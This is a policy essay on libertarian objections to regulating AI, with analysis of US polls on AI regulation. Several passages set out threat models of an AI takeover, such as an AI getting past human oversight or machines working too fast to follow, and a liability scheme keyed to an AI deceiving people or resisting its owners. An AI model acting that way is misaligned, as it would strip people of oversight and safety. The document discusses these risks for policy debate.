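Much of the recent criticism concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They argue that a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at almost every intellectual task, would kill everyone. Developers train such systems rather than programming them line by line, so they cannot specify exactly what the systems will aim for. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system with aims even slightly different from ours would pursue those aims relentlessly and remove anyone who interfered.

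Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, reviewed the book for the libertarian magazine Reason. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) objects that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers a series of thought experiments instead. He also objects to its definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Under that definition, a machine more intelligent than people is better than people at steering the world, so the definition already contains much of the conclusion.

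The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses the danger more bluntly. His *AI Will Save the World* (2023) describes AI as a technology that people own and control like any other. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from the venture capital firm Point Nine, quotes his claim that AI has no goals and does not want to kill anyone "because it's not alive". This is a poor argument, because a chess program is not alive either, but it reliably plays moves that defeat its opponent. An AI system could cause harm in the same way without wanting anything.

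Dean Ball, who feared that the June order would lead to licensing, makes a more careful case. In *2023*, an essay published in 2026, he expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within ten years. But he defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, and argues that even a brilliant mind cannot find patterns in data it lacks. He imagines asking a superintelligent AI to look at a dry planet and predict exactly where its rivers and lakes will lie 50 years after rain begins to fall. Ball thinks no calculation could produce the answer faster than waiting the 50 years.

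Ball adds, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that much useful knowledge is scattered among people and never written down. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, for example, depends on know-how that its staff hold collectively and no single employee has. Ball argues that an AI trying to take over the world would therefore have to run slow experiments, raise money, uncover secrets and get past human oversight many times. He is confident that these obstacles together would defeat it, even if nobody had built in safeguards.

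A reader commenting on the essay replied that taking over the world does not require predicting rivers. People build chip factories and run economies without such foresight, so machines able to do all the same work could manage without it too. This answers much of Ball's argument, since human conquerors have not been all-knowing either. Ball's point about time is harder to answer. If a takeover required years of experiments and construction, people might notice and stop it, unless machines were by then doing most of the work, too fast for anyone to follow.

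Ball also says he would support a ban on AI development if he believed that an AI could master molecular engineering almost overnight. By his own account, his opposition to a ban depends partly on a factual belief about how fast machines could act. He also thinks that people will misuse AI in ways that might be catastrophic, so he rejects only one of the two routes to an AI catastrophe.

In a Lawfare review, Chilson considers the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the aims its developers intend, whether an AI with other aims could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Someone who gives the pessimistic answer to each question a 50% chance, and treats the three as independent, should put the chance of extinction at one in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). That is far below the book's near-certainty,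 but few people would board an aircraft with a one-in-eight chance of crashing. Chilson's objection therefore works much better against the claim that everyone will die than against the claim that everyone might.

Other writers compare warnings about AI with past warnings of disasters that never happened. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell in *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk* (2023). Russell predicted in 1951 that human life might end before the century did unless a single world government controlled all the major weapons. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. Thierer thinks a world government would have created its own dangers and that Russell never seriously considered them.

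Past false alarms are a reasonable ground for caution about new ones, but there have been fewer of them than it sounds. *On AI Doom* examines the claim that every generation has expected the end, and finds that scientifically serious fears of human extinction began only with nuclear weapons. The record also could not include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

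Scientists have also underestimated nuclear dangers, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay that opponents of AI controls often attack. Bostrom (2019) recalls that physicists in the 1940s worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a new bomb would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first. A history of false alarms should lower listeners' initial estimate of a new danger, but they still have to examine the danger itself.

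### Doubts that regulation would work

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, defends what he calls permissionless innovation, a general freedom to develop new technology. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which makes developers wait until a regulator is satisfied. The losses from waiting are hard to see, because nobody can count the products that never appeared or the lessons engineers would have learned from trial and error. Thierer cites historians who blame regulation for cutting this learning short in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. An official who refuses a licence for an AI model may likewise never find out what the model would have done.

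Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, concede much of this. They expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate well, even for a new technology, and note that forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade. But they conclude that government should learn more now. *Radical Optionality* proposes building capable institutions with flexible powers and good information, at negligible cost to companies, so that officials can act competently if they have to. This is a good answer for reporting and testing, because officials can collect incident reports without understanding a model well enough to license it. Libertarians may still object that an agency with flexible powers will eventually use them.

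A related objection is that large companies will shape the rules to keep out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. Andreessen borrows the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers", which the economist Bruce Yandle coined for the two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists believed drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from selling alcohol illegally when the shops were closed. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Andreessen uses "Baptists" for sincere believers in AI doom and "bootleggers" for people who take advantage of the panic.

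Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small firms. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends all of it. But legislators can exempt small firms, and California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The largest companies are also not united in seeking regulation that would protect them from competitors. Meta and OpenAI have backed political committees that oppose restrictions on the industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Those committees complain that regulation would favour Anthropic, so capture by one company remains possible. The risk is greatest with licensing, because an agency then decides which companies may compete.

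The objection about China applies mainly to the strongest controls. Thierer argues that no major power will give up AI capabilities while its adversaries develop theirs. He points out that governments were increasing their spending on computing when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in March 2023. Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, made a similar argument against Pope Leo XIV's call for AI regulation. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* reports that he told the Aspen Ideas Festival in July 2026 that the pope was indirectly working for the Chinese Communists, because regulation would slow American companies.

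Rivals sometimes agree to limit dangerous weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear arms treaties, and Thierer accepts that agreements can help against some malicious uses of AI. But cheating on an AI agreement would be harder to detect. Inspectors can count missiles, and uranium and centrifuges have few other uses, while a Brookings scholar whom Thierer quotes points out that data and computing power have countless permitted uses. An American pause without a verified agreement would therefore be risky. The argument has much less force against a 30-day test before release or a duty to report incidents, neither of which would reduce the American lead much. A lead in building AI would also be of little use to a country that could not control what it built.

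### The fear of a world police state

Many of these writers think the greatest danger is the power a state would need to police AI. Bostrom's essay gives them the clearest description of that power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that almost certainly destroys civilisation unless governments become far better at policing people and cooperating with one another. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.

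Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon that could destroy a city, whatever the punishment. A world of 8 billion people would then have more than 8,000 attackers, and a police force that stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss more than 80. Because deterrence would fail, states would have to watch everyone closely enough to catch attackers while they were preparing.

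Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to AI systems. If the software detects suspicious behaviour, an officer reviews the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. States could monitor the entire world for about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of global economic output. Some governments might refuse, so he also considers a global authority able to compel them. He compares a country that refused surveillance on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

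Thierer replies that such a system might not prevent the catastrophe and would risk a different one, highly repressive state control of speech and movement. He argues that rogue governments would ignore it, and that scientists under constant watch might abandon research that makes the world safer. He also asks who would set it up, pay for it and run it. He cites *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 response by the economist Robin Hanson, which charges that Bostrom underrates these drawbacks.

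Bostrom's conclusion is more conditional than his critics suggest. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He argues in it that only such measures would give general protection against black balls, if any exist. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try something better. But he writes that he will say almost nothing about the downsides, and a libertarian who reads 1,000 words on the benefits of universal surveillance and a paragraph on its abuses may understandably suspect that he is proposing it.

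Thiel has built a theory of history around this fear. In *Apocalypse Now*, a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, he argues that stopping anyone from programming a dangerous AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". A government able to do that could control the whole world, and nobody could escape its taxes or police by moving abroad. People would never choose such a government in ordinary times, but they might if they feared extinction. Thiel therefore expects the Antichrist, the tyrant of Christian prophecy, to take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety.

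Thiel opposes state control of AI without claiming that AI is harmless. He told his interviewer that people should worry about both Armageddon and a world state, but more about the world state because hardly anyone does. This is a weak way to rank dangers, because neglect makes a danger more worth studying but no more likely. His second argument is that a society without growth becomes a fight over fixed resources and drifts towards tyranny. *EA as Antichrist*, an essay that sets out his reasoning step by step, adds the premise that AI is the only likely source of technological growth in the near future. If so, people should accept more risk from AI than they otherwise would. A listener who doubts that premise has much less reason to accept the conclusion.

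Thiel has since applied the theory to particular people. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him calling Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". The article describes the lectures as surprisingly libertarian, especially their attacks on financial surveillance and global taxation. But Thiel also praised the Cold War CIA for acting as a rogue agency and derided "lame libertarian abstractions", so he is an unreliable guide to what libertarians think. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* gives a sympathetic account for secular and religious readers.

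In July 2026 Peter Thiel and Sam Wolfe published an essay in First Things, a religious conservative journal, that portrays the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who speaks of ethics, safety and global coordination. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, replies that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. That reply attacks Thiel's motives but does not answer the essay's argument. Lichtenberg's better objection is that once regulators are cast as servants of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed.

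One answer to Thiel is that controls on frontier AI need not involve watching everyone. Companies train the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors can monitor. Such inspections work well for testing a few large companies but may not work for a lasting ban. Thierer notes that people can do some AI research on ordinary consumer hardware, and better methods tend to reduce the computing power a given model needs. Yudkowsky and Soares would already forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight, according to Chilson. They would also criminalise AI research and have an international coalition destroy rogue data centres, with air strikes if necessary. Few libertarians will believe their assurance, quoted by Chilson, that this would hardly affect most people's lives or the power of the state.

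A better answer for this audience is that a disaster could lead to the police state they fear. Bostrom suggests that if terrorists destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Someone who dreads mass surveillance therefore has a strong reason to prevent the first attack by milder means. Thiel could still reply that mild controls grow.

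### Distrust of companies and donors

Some of the best-known warnings come from people who sell AI. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, giving a 25 per cent chance that things go "really really badly", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the worst case as "lights out for all of us". A cynic might say that executives make such statements to advertise how powerful their products are and to invite rules that smaller rivals cannot afford.

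Cynics may be right about an executive's motives for warning about AI, but self-interest only weakens the warning as evidence of danger and doesn't show that AI is safe. That motive also fails to explain the warnings of Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut down the companies' main line of research. The same suspicion applies to Andreessen and Thiel, who invest in technology companies and stand to gain from light regulation.

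The complaint about donors is better supported. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants to make elite institutions take the extinction risk seriously. The most influential include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype. Both were also early investors in Anthropic. David Sacks calls the result the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

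Some of this money now pays for popular videos. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a programme with a planned budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single video that it paid an established creator to make. The makers of such videos have their own reasons to exaggerate. One changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title of a video about an Anthropic experiment, based on a detail deep in the research paper. The video had been a flop, but after the change it reached 10 million views.

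*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the partisan conservative newsletter The Dossier, adds an accusation of deceit to the complaint about donors. It says that two employees of the Center for AI Safety set up Humans First, a supposedly grassroots movement, without advertising where they worked. It also says that the Center has received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's philanthropy, and that the real purpose of AI safety is censorship. A reader commented that people in "the firearms world" had learned to distrust the word "safety" as a disguise for gun control. The newsletter is better evidence of what conservatives are hearing than of what Humans First intends. The article concedes that the prominent conservatives who have endorsed the cause may be sincere, and that the organisers did not create their views.

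Critics who call AI safety regulation censorship confuse rules to prevent catastrophes with rules about speech. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* treats people who fear extinction and people who want to control misinformation as separate factions, though it opposes both. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, not by what a chatbot says about politics. Still, an agency with power over AI models could later use it to control the opinions they output, and a promise from the current sponsors not to allow this would not bind their successors.

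Campaigners against regulation also have rich backers, including Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump, so listeners cannot decide whom to believe from funding alone. But donors do affect how much weight a warning deserves. Warnings from 20 organisations that one donor chose because they already agreed with him are much closer to one independent opinion than to 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company's safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that helping AI companies is not why safety advocates are raising the alarm. But he sees a "real risk" that many advocates are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. The best response to complaints about donors is to disclose the funding and rely on test results that opponents can check.

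### Remedies that need less of the state

Some people who share this distrust of the state still want protection from AI. The Brownstone Institute grew out of opposition to COVID-19 restrictions. Its *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* says that powerful technologies can do real harm, and that fear of AI could concentrate authority in institutions that were slow to admit their mistakes during the pandemic. People with this outlook seek remedies that require little trust in officials.

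Liability in court appeals to many libertarians, but it works badly when a company cannot pay for the harm or nobody is left to sue. In 2023 Hanson, who doubts that AI will suddenly escape control, proposed a way to make liability bite earlier. A developer would pay damages according to the formula

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm done, M is a fixed extra amount, F is a multiplier greater than 1, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include an AI that improves itself, deceives people or resists its owners. Suppose M is $1 million, F is 2 and an AI does $9 million of damage. With no warning signs, the developer would owe $10 million. With three, it would owe $80 million.

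The formula would make companies fear small accidents that resemble the start of a large one. In a related 2024 proposal, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested that courts award punitive damages when a modest accident could easily have become a disaster too large to compensate. Both schemes depend on small accidents happening first, so they would do little about an AI that behaved well until it could do enormous harm.

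Compulsory insurance would help ensure that companies could pay. Insurers would also have a financial reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more, so they would do some of a regulator's work without its powers. But insurers avoid risks they cannot price or that could bankrupt them. American nuclear operators have had to carry private insurance since 1957, under a federal law that also caps their liability. Insurance for AI catastrophes might need a similar cap, which would leave taxpayers or victims to bear any losses above it.

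Thierer prefers private standards and what he calls soft law, informal rules and norms that professional bodies, companies and governments develop together. In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, he presents this as a way to make AI systems safe while keeping governance responsive and pragmatic. Such standards can change quickly and draw on engineers' knowledge, but a reckless company can ignore them. In 2025, Ball suggested a compromise in which the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers, and developers who chose to join would gain some protection from lawsuits. Developers might choose the most lenient certifier, so the government would have to supervise the certifiers.

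Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fears both extinction from AI and the concentration of power that might follow attempts to prevent it. Since 2023 he has argued for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software, better vaccines and cleaner indoor air. These protect people without restricting what anyone may build, so they suit accelerationists as well as libertarians. They are more useful against hackers and engineered diseases than against a superintelligent AI that could look for gaps in every defence. In 2025, despite his distrust of central power, Buterin suggested that if liability proved too weak, the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

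Some of these writers also want to restrict what the government itself does with AI. Thierer generally opposes precautionary rules but says they may be needed for automated policing with facial recognition and for weapons such as killer robots. Ball argues that choosing an AI model's values is a form of expression protected by the First Amendment, so officials should not decide what counts as a well-behaved model. Limits like these would not restrain a private company's dangerous system, but they could make other controls more acceptable. A testing agency barred from using its access for surveillance or censorship is less threatening to people who fear both.

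### Which premise the objectors dispute

The case for state control depends on three premises: AI could cause a catastrophe, the state could make one less likely, and the state's new powers would do less harm than they prevent. Andreessen and Chilson mainly dispute that AI could cause a catastrophe. Ball disputes the danger of an AI takeover but not the danger of misuse. Thierer concentrates on the other two premises, and Thiel on the harm the state's new powers could do. More evidence of danger might therefore sway Ball, who has named a fact that would change his mind, but it could make Thiel more worried about a world state.

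The texts cannot show whether a writer doubted the danger before or after disliking the remedy, or how many people agree with the writer. Andreessen and Thiel are billionaires, and most of the others argue about policy for a living. In *Everyone Dies?*, the commentator Paul Jacob gives a rare example of an ordinary reader's reaction. He writes that he had been worrying about robots taking over and was glad to read Chilson's review, though he remains wary of what AI may do later. Only surveys can show how common that mixture of relief and worry is.

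## Surveys of attitudes to AI by party and by values

Most Republicans tell pollsters that AI worries them and that they want some rules for it. Pollsters with different sympathies have found this, so it is probably true. It is weaker evidence about people who object to state control, because pollsters almost always record party but rarely ask what respondents think of the state. The answers also depend heavily on the question. In one survey, 8 per cent of Americans said the government had done too much to regulate AI, while in another, 26 per cent of voters said they would leave AI to the free market.

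### Worry about AI

In June 2025 Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

The tie came as concern was rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their figure fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025. A Republican president who promotes AI took office during that time, though these surveys cannot show that he caused the fall. If both trends continued, Democrats should now be the more worried party.

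*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults carried out from 24 to 28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. It found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, as did 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. These results are not exactly comparable with Pew's figures on worry about AI, because people can worry about AI without wanting it to slow down. For example, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, quoted in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), expects people to overuse AI and become lazy, but says "the speed doesn't really bother me".

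Many people also accept that AI could endanger humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", though only 38 per cent were very concerned. The question is easy to agree with, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could reasonably be somewhat concerned. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that a Politico poll the same month used stronger wording and still found that 63 per cent saw "a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity".

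When Quinnipiac asked which of the two routes to disaster worried people more, 52 per cent chose harm by people using AI and 33 per cent chose harm by autonomous AI systems. Dean Ball, who expects misuse but not a takeover, is therefore closer to public opinion than critics who dismiss both risks.

### Which rules each party supports

The polls provide much stronger evidence that majorities of both parties support regulation than that the parties hardly differ in their support. Either pattern could be called bipartisan.

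The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks people whether the government has regulated AI too little, too much or about right. In its survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans chose "too little" (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). When it asked 1,320 adults the same question in June and July, the figures were 80 and 58 per cent (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The 5-point rise among Republicans is within the margin of error, about 6 points for a comparison of two groups of that size.

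Republicans support some specific measures more than they support regulation in general. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, in which 83 per cent of Republicans and 88 per cent of Democrats wanted the most powerful systems to have a guaranteed off switch. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so it had an interest in finding high support. By contrast, the state laws that followed SB 1047 left out that bill's disputed "kill switch".

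A University of Maryland survey found even less difference between the parties on labelling deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. It found that 83 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats supported requiring anyone who publicly shares a deepfake to label it. Few Republicans seem to have objected that such a rule compels speech, as a strict libertarian could.

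Many Republicans also accept government checks before a model's release. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes another AI Policy Institute poll, in which 64 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. This resembles licensing, but it is unclear from the word "review" whether officials could refuse permission, and some respondents may have imagined little more than an inspection. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured both a new federal agency for AI and a government-designed safety test.

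The gap between the parties depends on the question asked. The figures below are percentages from different samples. The question on safety and innovation comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. The question about Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, comes from Annenberg's survey in February and March.

| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
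|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 50 | 51 | 1 |
| Require labels on deepfakes | 83 | 81 | 2 |
| Require an off switch for the most powerful systems | 83 | 88 | 5 |
| Put safety before innovation | 73 | 80 | 7 |
| Government review before wide release | 64 | 76 | 12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 58 | 80 | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast | 54 | 76 | 22 |
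| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | 8 | 73 | 65 |

The parties nearly agree about safeguards that hardly anyone would oppose in principle. They differ more when they are judging how things are going under a Republican president. Republicans who say the government has regulated AI "about the right amount", as 31 per cent did in the summer, may be expressing confidence in Trump rather than opposition to regulation. The gap is very large when the question names politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center points out that this gap was smaller on AI than on the other issues it tested, but the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were only about 10 points wider. If voters came to associate AI regulation with one party's leaders, their answers to the other questions could divide in the same way.

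Republicans also support some uses of state power more than Democrats do. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the largest such gap was 11 points, on export controls. These are a very direct form of regulation, since they let officials forbid a private company to sell its product abroad. Republicans evidently do not share a general objection to the state interfering with AI companies.

### What happens when a rule has a cost

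People often support a policy until they hear what they would have to give up for it, so Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support was 86 per cent, with 9 per cent opposed. If Republicans were 30 per cent of the sample, more than half of them must have supported the standards, even if everyone who did not was a Republican.

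Slower AI development, the supposed drawback of safety standards, is a benefit to about three-quarters of the public. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options on pace, 30 per cent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down.

Falling behind China is a drawback that more people recognise, and it seems to reduce support a good deal. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach. In September 2026, the Politico poll asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce the risk from AI, and respondents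 were split. Trump's voters particularly valued keeping the lead.

Both polls mentioned foreign competition, but the Fox question let people choose a careful approach without accepting that America would lose its lead. The nine months between the polls may also explain some of the difference. Even so, 80 per cent support for a careful approach is weak evidence that as many people would accept a pause.

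Concern about China is different from hostility to regulation. In the AP-NORC survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries such as China highly important. The same concern can lead them to support export controls, government testing for security flaws, or public spending on AI. To measure dislike of the state, a poll would have to name a burden that the state itself imposes, such as giving officials access to a company's computers or making a small firm wait a year for permission. The harm in the Politico question is a loss to a foreign rival, which would trouble a nationalist who likes strong government at least as much as it would trouble a libertarian.

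A test on data centres suggests that people distinguish between controlling a technology and stopping it. *Views of AI and data centers*, from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, tested two replies to an argument for building more data centres to create jobs and compete with China. A reply that supported building them while protecting consumers and the environment and making technology companies pay their fair share beat the argument by 44 points. A reply that called for slowing or stopping construction beat it by 4 points. The second reply also attacked "tech billionaires", so the difference may not be due entirely to the policy. Most people's objections to a local data centre also have little to do with AI catastrophe.

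### Trust in the government that would regulate

In a March 2025 Pew survey of 3,605 adults, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, which may surprise readers who think of Republicans as the anti-government party. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to do so. For the European Union, the figures were 33 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats.

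Trump had returned to office two months earlier, and many respondents probably took a question about the United States to be about his administration. A libertarian's distrust would not depend on who was president. Democrats were the more distrustful party, but they have been more likely than Republicans to say that the government has done too little to regulate AI. This suggests that distrust of the government does not by itself make people oppose AI rules. Many Democrats seem to distrust the government because it regulates too weakly.

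By the autumn of 2026, distrust of politicians on AI was widespread. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough, and wanted the government to write new regulations (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). In the AP-NORC survey, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party would do better than the other.

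People trust AI companies even less. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people must therefore distrust both the companies and the politicians who would control them, as anti-establishment populists do. Their trust in government alone would not predict whether they support regulation.

### Questions that invite agreement

In many polls on AI, respondents say whether they support a safeguard that sounds reasonable. Those without an opinion tend to say yes, because agreeing is easy and the question gives them no reason to refuse.

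The share of people who report no opinion depends partly on whether the pollster allows that answer. In *Trump and AI*, 19 per cent of likely voters approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 52 per cent disapproved and 29 per cent were unsure. Less than two weeks later, AP-NORC found that 31 per cent of adults approved and 67 per cent disapproved, leaving 2 per cent without an answer. Opinion probably did not harden that quickly. It seems more likely that many people choose a side when pollsters expect them to, even if they have barely thought about the subject.

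Suppose that 56 per cent of the public want safety standards for AI, 14 per cent oppose them and 30 per cent have no view. If everyone without a view says yes to a question that gives only the case for standards, support will be 86 per cent. If a second question also gives the case against, and those without a view split evenly, support will be 71 per cent, 15 points lower, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

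A few pollsters have asked questions that offer both sides. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a survey of 1,074 likely voters on 16, 17 and 20 September 2026. Sixty-four per cent thought the government needs to regulate AI, up from 61 per cent in March, while 26 per cent thought it should stay out of the way and let the free market decide, and 10 per cent were unsure. Rasmussen has a conservative following and no obvious reason to exaggerate demand for regulation, so the 38-point lead for regulation is better evidence than the larger figures from one-sided questions.

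Republicans also supported mandatory testing when offered alternatives. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports a poll of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules. In the poll, 71 per cent chose mandatory testing, 17 per cent chose voluntary testing and 12 per cent chose release without any testing. Three weeks later Trump signed the order that made testing voluntary. The AI Policy Institute found in its June poll that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative. Both groups wrote the alternatives themselves, though, and an opponent would have described mandatory testing less favourably, perhaps as giving federal officials control over which software Americans may use.

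The word "regulation" puts some people off, but a specific rule is not always more popular. Republicans were 25 points more likely to want an off switch than to say that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some of that difference is due to the policy, because an off switch is a feature of a machine, whereas "regulation" may bring to mind officials, forms and fines. A specific proposal can also be less popular than the general idea if it makes a cost obvious, as a universal basic income would to respondents who expect to pay for it.

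### How firmly people hold these views

Quinnipiac found that 71 per cent of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI. That preference would strongly affect elections if voters cared enough about the issue to put it ahead of party loyalty.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that AI is usually not why voters choose a party. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 39 per cent of voters wanted Republicans to win the House of Representatives, but only 29 per cent thought the Republican Party would do a better job on AI. At least 10 per cent of all voters, or about a quarter of those who wanted a Republican House, therefore backed the party without thinking it better on AI. Similarly, 51 per cent wanted Democrats to win and 42 per cent thought the Democratic Party better on AI, so many of its supporters also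 had other reasons for their choice.

Sixteen per cent of voters had no opinion on which party would do better on AI, compared with 4 to 6 per cent on the other six issues, which included health care, the economy and immigration.

Republicans seem especially unsure what Trump wants on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77 per cent of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy, and 42 per cent were not sure. Asked whether he puts innovation or safety first, 42 per cent of Republicans said innovation, 28 per cent said safety and 30 per cent did not know. Much of the current Republican support for AI rules may therefore come from people who do not realise that they disagree with Trump. That support could weaken if they found out, or it could survive if they care more about the danger than about agreeing with him.

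### Studies that measure values

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023) comes closer than any of these polls to measuring dislike of the state. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults online in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Before mentioning AI, they measured individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and distrust of technology with four statements each, adapting those on individualism and egalitarianism from Kahan's scales. Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, whether AI should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government".

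Respondents supported careful management of AI very strongly, and government regulation noticeably less. Some people evidently want AI controlled but would rather the state did not do it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that governments could manage AI through institutions that Americans trust more than the federal government, such as universities and the armed forces. That might satisfy populists who distrust officials, but libertarians would still object if the rules were compulsory.

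A model using people's background, political orientation and expected benefits from AI explained 8 per cent of the variation in support for government regulation. Adding the four values, which include individualism and distrust of technology, raised this to 20 per cent, so individualism accounts for only part of the increase. Values added much less in Kahan and Braman's data on gun permits, though the statistics are not strictly comparable.

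Expecting to benefit from AI made people much more willing to see it used but had little effect on whether they wanted the government to regulate it. Support for regulation was more closely related to political orientation and individualism, which O'Shaughnessy and colleagues interpret as signs of people's views on regulation in general. The link between individualism and views on regulation is partly true by definition, since individualism in Kahan's sense includes disliking government interference. But the results suggest that some people apply their existing view of the state to AI, and that persuading them AI is useless or harmful might not change that view.

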